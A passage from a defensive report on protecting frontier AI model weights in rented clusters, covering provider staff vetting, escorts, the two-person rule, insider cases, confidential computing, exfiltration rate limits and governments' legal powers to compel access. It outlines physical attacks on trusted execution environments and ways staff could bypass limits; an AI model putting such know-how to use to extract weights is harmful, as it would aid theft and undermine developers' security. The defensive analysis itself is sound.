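Microsoft's work for the Pentagon is the best-documented example of escorts who didn't understand enough. The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft employed engineers around the world, including in China, to maintain its cloud. So from about 2016 it had "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, type the engineers' commands into the Pentagon's systems. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, exposed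 the arrangement in July 2025.

An engineer in China would file a ticket to take on a job, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met in a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort pasted them in, often after little inspection. One escort told the reporters, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. It advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour and listed technical skills as preferred, not required.

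Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data and that it trained the escorts. It also reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. A former Microsoft vice president said that audit logs could reveal problems. ProPublica found no proof that an engineer had used the arrangement to attack the government. However, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system accepted that an escort wouldn't notice a malicious script with an innocent name. He said that having an escort present provided a recording and a witness.

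Within days Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China for Pentagon systems. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department. The plan did not mention foreign engineers. The Pentagon opened an investigation and issued new rules in September. According to ProPublica, escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must identify the escort, the visitor, the visitor's country of origin and every command. In December a defence law banned anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from accessing the Pentagon's cloud (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

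Supervision of the maintenance staff failed. Under federal guidance, escorts for on-site maintenance were already supposed to be technically qualified, but Microsoft's escorts often were not. The customer did not notice the problem for nearly a decade, partly because the paperwork omitted where the remote maintenance staff worked. A developer should therefore ask its provider which countries these staff work from, and ask to watch an escorted session.

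Poor escorting can undo much of the benefit of a short list. Suppose that 200 of the people removed from the hypothetical provider's list still visit under escort during the year, and that escorts would miss one theft in four. At a rate of one bad actor per 10,000 people, the visitors add about 0.5% to the annual risk of theft, on top of the 0.75% from the 75 people with unsupervised access. If escorts would miss every theft, the visitors add 2%, and most of the risk comes from people who were removed from the list.

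### The two-person rule

Vetting may miss a malicious person, and an escort may also be malicious. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in any sensitive action, which is meant to prevent any one person from doing serious harm alone.

The SL5 draft requires two SenL-5 holders to be present at all times in the areas where the weights are. It also requires two approvals for sensitive commands, and at least one must come from a SenL-5 custodian if the command affects the weights. Software can enforce this by holding a command until the second approval arrives. For the most important keys, a system can split each key between two people so that neither part is useful alone. Without such enforcement, a written rule relies on both people following it.

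In the simplest case, a theft now requires two bad actors. If people still turn bad independently, the yearly chance of having at least two bad actors falls from 22% to about 2.6% with 2,500 people. With 75 people, it falls from 0.75% to about 0.003%, or one in 36,000. These figures overstate the danger, because the two would also have to work together on the same job.

Accomplices rarely come together by chance, though. A thief can pay a colleague, threaten one or ask for a favour that seems harmless. According to the US indictment of Ding, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China, which made it look as though he was at work.

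| What a theft requires | 2,500 people | 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| One bad actor | 22% | 0.75% |
| Two who turn bad independently | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| One who can win over or fool a partner one time in ten | 2.5% | 0.07% |

For the short list, a recruited or deceived partner is about 27 times as likely as two independent thieves. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, suggests rotating duties so that a thief can't count on being paired with a friend. It also helps to require that the second person understand what they are approving, because the lack of such understanding was the weakness in Microsoft's escorting.

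A manager with authority over both members of a pair can defeat the two-person rule without corrupting either of them. If the manager orders them to move a server to another room, both may believe the order is legitimate. Oliver Habryka had this sort of theft in mind when he argued that Anthropic was exposed to its cloud providers. If five managers have that power, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 0.05%, or about 18 times the chance of two independent thieves among the 75.

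The best remedy is for the developer to employ one member of each pair, so that no manager at the provider can give orders to both. The provider owns the building and could still lock the developer's employee out, but the developer would notice at once. Similarly, a government order to the provider would normally reach only the provider's employee.

The two-person rule is expensive because filling one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, so each pair takes ten. The 30 technicians in the hypothetical provider's crew could keep three pairs on duty at a time. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 chips during a 54-day training run for Llama 3, a model it released in 2024. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, or roughly five for each pair on an eight-hour shift. Many of these faults need only a restart,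 so three pairs might manage, but if the provider underestimates the workload, technicians will soon be going in alone.

### Noticing misuse and ending access

In three other well-known cases, the person or company at fault already had some legitimate access, so a lock on the door would have made little difference.

Ding joined Google in May 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the thefts began three years later, when an early-stage Chinese company was courting him. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material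 to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. His lawyer had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In October the US government sanctioned the company Ding had founded in China and four investment entities.

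Vetting Ding in 2019 could hardly have revealed an approach made in 2022, and closing his accounts on his last day would have been too late, because the documents had already left. Google's monitoring of outgoing data failed because, according to the indictment, he pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files. Limits on outgoing traffic can be much stricter for a cluster than for an engineer's laptop, because weights are large and have few legitimate destinations.

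The Twitter case is closer to what a developer should fear from a provider. In 2014 and 2015, people working for Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees to obtain information about the kingdom's critics. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed relations with media figures in the Middle East. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. US prosecutors said Alzabarah looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. Twitter confronted and suspended him in December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge initially sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

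The main failure at Twitter was that Alzabarah's access went well beyond his job. He had to keep servers running, which didn't require reading individual users' details. Twitter also took about six months to act on a pattern of searches that had no business purpose. Both men already worked at Twitter when the recruiters approached them, so better screening at hiring would probably not have helped. A provider's control-plane engineer is in much the same position as Alzabarah, with broad technical access and no ordinary need to look at the customer's data.

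The third case, from April 2026, in which contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models, appears to be the incident described in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on developers' security. According to the essay, an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Few details are public, but the contractor's access seems to have been too broad, since a credential for one task should not open a restricted model. The group used the model but did not copy its weights, so the incident was less serious than a theft from a training cluster.

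The same essay rates frontier developers at roughly SL3, higher than the outside estimates of about SL2, but cites no audit to support the rating.

Ending people's access when they no longer need it is the simplest step, but it is easy to neglect. If a fifth of the 75 people leave each year and the provider takes 30 days to close each person's accounts and cancel their badge, then on an average day at least one former employee can still get in. The provider should do both on the day a person leaves, and change any shared passwords that person knew. It should do the same when someone moves to another team. The developer can check this every month by comparing the provider's staff list with the active badges and accounts.

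### Nationality rules and the supply of staff

In response to the Microsoft case, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access his department's systems. The rules the Pentagon issued two months later were looser, allowing escorted staff from "non-adversarial countries". Accounts of the December law differ on what it bans. Dudley and Burke describe a rule about where people are based, as does Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), but GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes one about citizenship. A location rule would affect a Canadian working in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working in Seattle, and a citizenship rule would do the opposite.

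The usual objection to citizenship rules is that they punish people for their origin. They may also be illegal for a private company, because US law generally forbids employers to select staff by national origin or citizenship unless the government requires it. Just Security recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct instead. US arms-export rules provide a model, since they don't always bar access based on nationality alone. Under one provision, companies can screen for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business or financial ties there.

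Defenders of stricter rules point out that some governments have more power over their citizens than others. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. This is a strong argument against letting engineers in China maintain the machines remotely, because the government can reach them there. The argument is weaker for engineers who have lived outside China for years, although the government could still put pressure on their relatives at home.

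Nationality is also a crude filter. Abouammo was a US citizen, so a ban on foreigners would have stopped only one of the two men at Twitter. Suppose that 15 of the 75 people with access come from countries of concern and that each is three times as likely as a colleague to become a bad actor. Replacing all 15 with people of ordinary risk would cut the expected number of bad actors by about 29%. Reducing the number of people with access from 2,500 to 75 cuts it by 97% without screening anyone by nationality.

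A developer may still have to record the nationality of the provider's technicians. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, inside or outside the country, to access two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. If a similar order covered the weights of a model in training, the developer might have to know within hours which technicians were foreign.

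The other common objection is that strict vetting leaves too few people to do the work. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure covers researchers and is weak evidence about technicians, but the objection partly applies to them too. Microsoft rejected the idea of hiring only US citizens for the Pentagon's cloud because of the cost, according to the manager who negotiated the arrangement. One of Insight Global's escorts said they got their jobs because they had clearances, not because they were software engineers, so strict vetting had produced supervisors without the skills to supervise.

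Grading the checks by access reduces the problem. If 60% of suitable applicants are willing to undergo vetting and pass it, a provider needs 125 applicants to fill 75 posts, but more than 4,100 to fill 2,500. People outside the short list need only ordinary employment checks, as long as they can't reach the machines. Providers in small towns may still struggle to find 30 skilled technicians who are willing to disclose their finances and travel. In such places the developer may have to pay for relocation or higher wages, and should allow time for vetting before the first chips arrive.

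## Reducing what the provider has to be trusted with

Vetting and supervision make provider staff less likely to misuse their access. Encryption and hardware isolation can make that access less useful, so that a dishonest technician who copies a disk or taps a cable gets only encrypted data. Each measure blocks only some of the ways to reach the weights.

### Keys that the developer holds

The easiest measure is to encrypt checkpoints before they reach the provider's storage. In the usual method, envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the file, and a separate key-management service holds a second key that encrypts the data key. A thief who copies the disk can't read the checkpoints unless the service decrypts the data key.

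The protection therefore depends on who runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares three places to put it. The paper covers running finished models and excludes training, but the choice of where to keep the keys is much the same for both.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass the access rules. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could also change those rules and decrypt everything.

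A key service on the developer's own machine, outside the provider's buildings, avoids both problems, but the developer must build it securely and protect its connection to the cluster. The last option is to create the keys inside the protected hardware and never let them out. RAND's weight-security report in effect requires this at SL4 and SL5, but it is awkward because some protected environments have no permanent storage and lose their keys when they shut down. For most developers renting a cluster today, running the key service on their own machine is probably the best compromise, and it also reduces what the provider could hand over under a legal order.

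Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models, except when someone needs to load the weights. That would be difficult during training, because a large cluster can have dozens of interruptions a day, and after many of them the software has to reload an encrypted checkpoint. A more practical rule is to let the service answer requests automatically but raise an alarm when they outnumber known faults.

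Encrypted storage doesn't protect weights while they are in use, so the developer also needs a way to make sure the keys go only to machines that will.

### Releasing keys only to machines that pass a check

Confidential computing runs the developer's software in an isolated part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. As Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), this separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data. In a training cluster, a machine would get its keys in five steps:

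1. **Secure boot.** As the machine starts, each piece of firmware checks the digital signature on the next before running it. Nvidia's chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. **Measurement.** The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded.
3. **Attestation.** The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a private key that its maker built in or certified.
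4. **Verification.** The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.
5. **Key release.** The service encrypts the data key so that only the environment that passed the check can unlock it.

If a control-plane engineer installs altered software, the fingerprint changes and the machine gets no key. But a matching fingerprint only shows that the machine is running an approved version, and that version may have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an old version with a known flaw stays on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, pass the check and then exploit the flaw. An attacker could also add malicious code while the developer is building the software. To catch this, two parties can compile the same source code separately and compare the results.

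Training is harder to protect this way than inference, the running of a finished model. Engineers often revise training code during a run, and each revision needs a new entry on the approved list, whereas a program that loads finished models may rarely change. Training software also has to save the weights regularly, so reviewers must check that it encrypts every checkpoint before saving it.

Confidential mode also makes debugging harder. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the full mode turns off the chips' performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. Engineers will want to use Nvidia's development mode, which turns the counters back on, when a run slows down, but the key service should not send real weights to a machine in that mode.

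### Encrypted links between chips

Weights and gradients also travel between chips, where someone with the right equipment could read them. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chips. But when several Hopper chips work together in its multi-chip protected mode, the traffic between them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, is unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attacker could read this traffic, although equipment for tapping NVLink may be hard to get.

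The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink for groups of up to eight chips. Nvidia's latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this, and Nvidia says it is in full production.

A frontier training run uses many racks. A cluster of 100,000 chips contains 12,500 eight-chip servers or about 1,390 Vera Rubin racks, and the traffic between them crosses an ordinary network that the provider often runs. The developer can encrypt this traffic, but on Blackwell this makes it much slower, because in confidential mode the network card cannot read the AI chip's memory directly and data has to go through the main processor.

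Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each chip on the encrypted path to the processor. Large training clusters commonly give each chip a network connection of about 50 gigabytes per second. If a training step normally spends a tenth of its time waiting for the network, and that wait becomes five times as long, the whole step takes 40% longer.

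This is a rough estimate, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers. A new standard called TDISP could remove the detour by bringing the network card inside the protected environment, but the system they tested did not yet support it.

The provider also keeps some control inside the server. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, and found that the customer could verify the processor and the AI chips but not the provider-run software that configures the NVLink switches. Encryption should limit what a misconfigured switch could reveal, but the customer still has to trust the provider's configuration.

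### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200 chips. With protection, training took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Encrypting traffic between chips accounted for almost all of the extra time, and the calculations ran at normal speed.

| Test | Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
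|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training, 16-bit | 11–13% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training, 8-bit | 24% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Inference, well configured | About 1.5–3% less output |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Inference | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference, several models | 13–27% less output |

Nvidia published its figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Much of the gap between the inference results comes from software. Yin and Wang traced most of the performance loss they measured to programs that exchange many small pieces of data with the AI chip, and changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Their numbers come from single runs, and employees of companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing ran all three tests.

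In an older academic study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger slowdown. They emulated the encryption on four chips, and training steps took 8.68 times as long on average. For the largest model they tested, tuning reduced the slowdown to about threefold. The B200 measurements are a better guide to current hardware, at least within one server.

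A 13% slowdown adds 13 days to a run that would take 100 days and cost $1 billion without protection. If the provider charges by time, it also adds $130 million. The final bill would depend largely on the network between servers, so a developer should run a trial on several hundred chips before signing a contract for a whole cluster.

There is much less public evidence about training on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google's Private AI Compute service, launched in November 2025, processes users' requests on TPUs in isolated environments, but that is inference on Google's own models. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to offer fully encrypted data paths to Trainium2. Neither is a measured, attested training service that an outside developer can rent.

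A developer using these chips should ask which links they encrypt, whether the chip signs its own attestation and whether those answers apply to training. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that when a developer spreads its weights across several kinds of hardware, they are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre.

### Designs that shut out the provider's operators

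Cloud providers can also design their machines to restrict what their own staff can do. Amazon's Nitro System, which came up in the debate over Anthropic's policy, moves storage, networking and management onto separate hardware. Amazon's promise of no operator access is part of its service terms. The design protects against an administrator acting alone even if the AI chip has no confidential mode.

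NCC Group's favourable review of Nitro dates from 2023, so it can't show that every machine still matches the design. The firm also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute in 2025. It found some weaknesses, including in the attestation system, but concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of users' data being exposed unless the company as a whole decided to expose it. That exception is close to the situation Oliver Habryka described, in which a provider's executives order a theft. A provider that writes the firmware, runs the control plane and owns the building could change all of them to carry out such an order.

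Operators who can't read the data on a machine may still be able to shut it down, copy it or change its settings through the control plane. Before relying on a provider's claim of "no operator access", a developer should ask which of these actions the provider's staff can still take, and whether an outside reviewer examined the machines in use or only the design.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

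In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. All three require physical access to the server, which a provider's technicians have.

| Attack | Research teams | Result | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Secrets from Intel's older SGX system, including attestation keys | Up to about $1,000 |
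| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | Ability to read and change memory that SGX protects | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and others | Keys from current Intel and AMD systems, in some cases attestation keys | Under $1,000 |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and KU Leuven give the costs of the first two. *TEE.fail* notes that earlier work put the price of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

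TEE.fail matters most for AI training because Nvidia's scheme relies on the main processor's protection. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers showed that an attacker with stolen attestation keys could run AI workloads unprotected while making them appear protected. A developer's key service would then send the keys for the weights to an unprotected machine. The Hacker News also reported that TEE.fail was not known to have been used outside research.

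Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD wrote that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise kept its existing exclusion of such attacks. After Battering RAM, Intel had pointed customers to an extra memory-encryption feature on some processors and urged them to protect their machines physically. The researchers behind Battering RAM confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates could not remove the flaw.

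The exclusion is partly an engineering choice. Protecting terabytes of memory at full speed requires simple encryption. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), identical data can produce identical encrypted data in these systems, and TEE.fail exploited that property. Stronger schemes are slower or cover less memory.

Chip makers also expect the cloud operator to guard the building, and the survey describes confidential cloud products as essentially collaborations between the two. That division of work makes sense if the customer fears other customers or remote hackers. But a customer who fears the operator must still trust it to guard the servers, even though the hardware was supposed to make trusting the operator unnecessary.

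Nvidia's position is less clear. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against devices that tap processor memory among the company's goals, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail, which appeared two months later, uses equipment costing less than $1,000. Judged by price, that equipment is hard to call sophisticated, so developers should ask Nvidia in writing whether its guarantee covers TEE.fail.

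A developer can limit the damage by releasing keys only to the chips in its cluster, so that a key stolen from a machine elsewhere is useless. Its key service can also raise an alarm if the same chip appears in two places. These checks don't stop a technician who attacks a machine in the cluster, so the developer still depends on the two-person rule, cameras and inspections after repairs. Confidential computing on today's chips is therefore useful against remote administrators, but it doesn't justify leaving technicians alone with the servers.

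### What the SL5 draft asks of future chips

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would make each AI chip defend itself even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Its main requirements are:

- an identity key and key storage inside the chip that the main processor can't read
- memory isolation that the chip controls, whatever software runs on the server
- data that stays encrypted until it is inside the chip, and encrypted links between chips
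- protection against physical tampering wherever data exists unencrypted, possibly including automatic erasure
- a check that every program is signed before the chip runs it

Current chips fall short, partly because Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor, whose security TEE.fail broke. Sources also disagree about whether Blackwell's on-chip memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes it as encrypted, while Yin and Wang describe it as protected only by access controls. Yin and Wang measured little loss of memory speed, which fits their account but doesn't prove it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, found that Nvidia's closed design makes such questions hard for outsiders to settle.

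Signed code is not enough either, because an attacker who controls the main processor might combine several permitted operations into a sequence that copies the weights out. One solution in the draft is for the chip to check the order of operations as well. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this without relying on the main processor. Another solution is to allow only larger blocks of code that the developer has already checked for leaks. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would be more work for the developer.

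Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because hardware security features take years to develop. They also want developers to test a sample of chips before accepting delivery, for example by checking that the main processor can't read protected memory. When a developer rents, the provider usually takes delivery, so the developer's order should include the right to run that test.

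### Limiting how fast data can leave

The large size of the weights gives the defender an advantage that doesn't depend on encryption. If the connection out of the cluster is slow enough, copying the model over it takes too long to be worthwhile. For a file of S bytes and a connection of r bits per second, the time in seconds is

t = 8S / r

The hypothetical model from earlier has 2 terabytes of weights and a full checkpoint of 14 terabytes. A thief could shrink the weights to half a terabyte by compressing them to four bits each, with some loss of quality.

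| Outgoing limit | Compressed weights, 0.5 TB | Weights, 2 TB | Full checkpoint, 14 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 185 days | 3.5 years |

Limited to 1 megabit per second, the cluster can still send out 10.8 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for logs and test results but far too little for moving checkpoints. A developer choosing a limit should use the checkpoint's compressed size and assume that a thief may go unnoticed for weeks.

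The SL5 draft applies this idea in what it calls weight enclaves, small isolated networks that hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and hardware limits its outgoing traffic. Anything too large for the limit leaves on encrypted drives under guard. Software that needs a lot of data from the model runs inside the enclave and sends out only the results.

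This could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites exchange gradients constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging them once a day on physical drives, but they call the idea speculative and list the problem as an open question.

In a rented cluster, the limit on outgoing data is often a setting on a switch that the provider runs. An engineer who can change the setting from 1 megabit to 10 gigabits per second cuts the time needed to send out 2 terabytes from 185 days to 27 minutes. The engineer may also control the traffic logs and could restore the old setting afterwards. The limit would still slow down an outsider who had broken into the developer's software but had no help from the provider.

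To restrain the provider as well, the developer needs its own device limiting the rate of outgoing data on the only cable out, in a locked cabinet that the provider's staff can't open alone. The device should be physically unable to exceed the limit, so that no change of settings can defeat it. The developer also has to look for other routes out. Servers usually have a separate management network, which needs the same limit.

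Storage is easier to overlook. If the run saves its checkpoints to the provider's shared storage service, each save sends 14 terabytes out of the cluster at full speed, and the limit on the internet connection doesn't protect anything already in storage. The developer then has to put the storage behind that limit too or rely entirely on encryption with keys that the provider can't reach.

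## Judging what a government can order a provider to hand over

Even an honest provider may have to give a government a customer's data under a legal order, which is known as compelled access. Vetting staff doesn't prevent this, because the staff who copy the data are obeying the law. The two-person rule doesn't help either if both people work for the company that received the order.

A developer can judge the risk by asking three questions about each government:

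1. Does it have power over the provider?
2. Could its laws make the provider hand over model weights, or only communications and customer records?
3. May the provider tell the developer about the demand?

One provider may have to obey several governments. It is subject to the courts of the country where it is incorporated, and a parent company can usually give orders to its subsidiaries, so the parent's government has power over it too. A government can also arrest staff who live in or travel to its country, and send officers to the building if the hardware is there.

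If a government can demand weights in secret, the developer needs technical protection or a different provider, because it will get no chance to object. If the provider is allowed to tell the developer about a demand, prompt notice gives the developer time to go to court. A government that can get only customer records is a smaller worry, although the records could show how many chips a training run uses and when it started.

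### US warrants and the CLOUD Act

US investigators usually get data from cloud companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. They generally need a warrant to read stored files, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that such a warrant did not reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Congress reversed that result in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

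A US provider therefore can't escape a warrant by building data centers abroad. Lawyers disagree about what counts as control of data. Some US courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain it in practice. A US parent's promise never to touch its European subsidiary's data could matter under the first test, but under the second the parent may still have control if its engineers can log in. Foreign companies that do enough business in the United States can also fall under the law.

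It is less clear whether the law covers weights, since it was written for communications and customer records. But US law defines an electronic communication as a transfer of data of almost any kind. For companies that sell computing to the public, the Stored Communications Act also covers material their machines produce by processing what a customer has sent. A prosecutor could argue that weights fit this description, because the developer uploads training data and the provider's chips compute the weights from it. The developer's lawyers could reply that a trained model is not a message to anyone, or that a cluster built for one customer is not a service to the public. No US court is known to have decided the point. The question hardly matters for a cluster inside the United States, because an ordinary search warrant can cover any property that is evidence of a crime, including a drive that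 holds weights.

The requirement that a warrant relate to a suspected crime is a firmer limit. An investigation into stolen training data might justify a warrant for a model's weights, but an agency that simply wanted a copy of the model would not have grounds for one and would probably approach the developer directly.

A provider may normally tell its customer about a warrant. But under the delayed-notice section of the chapter reproduced by the UMKC School of Law, a judge can order the provider not to if telling the customer could endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously harm the investigation. Business customers have some extra protection in practice, because guidance the US Justice Department issued in December 2017 tells prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself where practical. The guidance doesn't give the company a right to insist on this.

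### Microsoft's testimony in France

The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) records that two Microsoft France executives, legal director Anton Carniaux and public-sector technical director Pierre Lagarde, appeared before an inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft held for UGAP, which buys for French schools and town halls. They asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the US government without French consent. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that", in the translation by All About Industries. ActuIA quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

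Microsoft also told the senators that no European company had been affected so far, PPC Land reports. That is compatible with Carniaux's testimony, which was about what the law could require, not what had happened. Outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's assurance, because a secrecy order would prevent the company from correcting it. The testimony concerned public-sector records, so it doesn't settle whether a provider could be ordered to hand over model weights. It does show, by Microsoft's own account, that keeping data in a European data centre doesn't protect it from a US order.

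A French Senate committee later described the use of foreign cloud providers as a risk to French control over data. But it narrowed a bill meant to reduce reliance on them, partly because the bill would have been costly and technically difficult for some local authorities to carry out.

### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act serves intelligence agencies, so it requires no suspicion of a crime. A special court approves the agencies' general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. Every target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

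In April 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that have to help with surveillance under FISA Section 702. The new definition includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions, mainly places such as homes, hotels and restaurants, and notes that the definition covers a provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents. The New York Times reported that the change was a response to a court ruling in favour of a data-centre company. A data-centre company that only houses a developer's servers could now qualify, even if it has no account on them.

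The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the wider definition narrowly. In testimony to Congress, the Brennan Center (2026), an advocacy group, objected that the wording covers "a dizzying range" of US companies. The promise may describe what the government does now, but the definition's text is a better guide to what another administration could do.

For a US developer, section 702's limit on who can be targeted matters more than its definition of a provider. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a US person, so an agency may not target it under section 702 to get its weights. The agency could target a foreign engineer who works for the developer abroad, and would collect that engineer's emails, including any with code attached. A French developer renting from a US provider has no such protection. Agencies identify targets by email addresses and phone numbers, which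 works better for collecting messages than for collecting data from training clusters, but they could plausibly reach a foreign developer's cloud storage if its contents have intelligence value.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but directives already issued to providers remain in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Providers keep their protection from lawsuits, and the FISA court can still hold them in contempt if they refuse to comply. The court approved the latest procedures on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so collection can continue until March 2027.

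Precedent is unfavorable to providers that resist after the repeal, as some commentators thought they might. In 2008 the court enforced a directive against Yahoo that had been issued under an earlier surveillance law, which had since expired. Documents released in 2014 show that the government had threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day.

Supporters in Congress want to restore section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Either way, the developer should expect no warning, because providers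 must keep the surveillance secret when they assist.

### The UK's notices and warrants

The British government could obtain model weights through an equipment interference warrant, which authorises the state to get into computers. Under Part 5 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, such a warrant can cover communications, data about equipment and "any other information", which is broad enough to include weights. The warrant can name an organisation or a particular location. A minister must consider it necessary and proportionate, on grounds such as national security or serious crime, and a judicial commissioner must normally approve it.

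Telecommunications operators must help carry out these warrants. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the same act defines these operators broadly, to include anyone who controls a data transmission system that is partly in the UK or "controlled from the United Kingdom". A cloud provider would find it difficult to win the argument that a training cluster exists to calculate and not to transmit, because thousands of chips exchange gradients over its network.

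The government can also prepare for future warrants by issuing a technical capability notice, which requires an operator to maintain the ability to help and may require it to remove encryption "applied by or on behalf of that operator". The operator must not disclose the notice to anyone without permission. It can ask for a review and need not comply with the disputed part in the meantime, but it may not make changes that would reduce its ability to help. During a review, a provider might therefore be unable to introduce stronger encryption that a developer had asked for, or to explain why.

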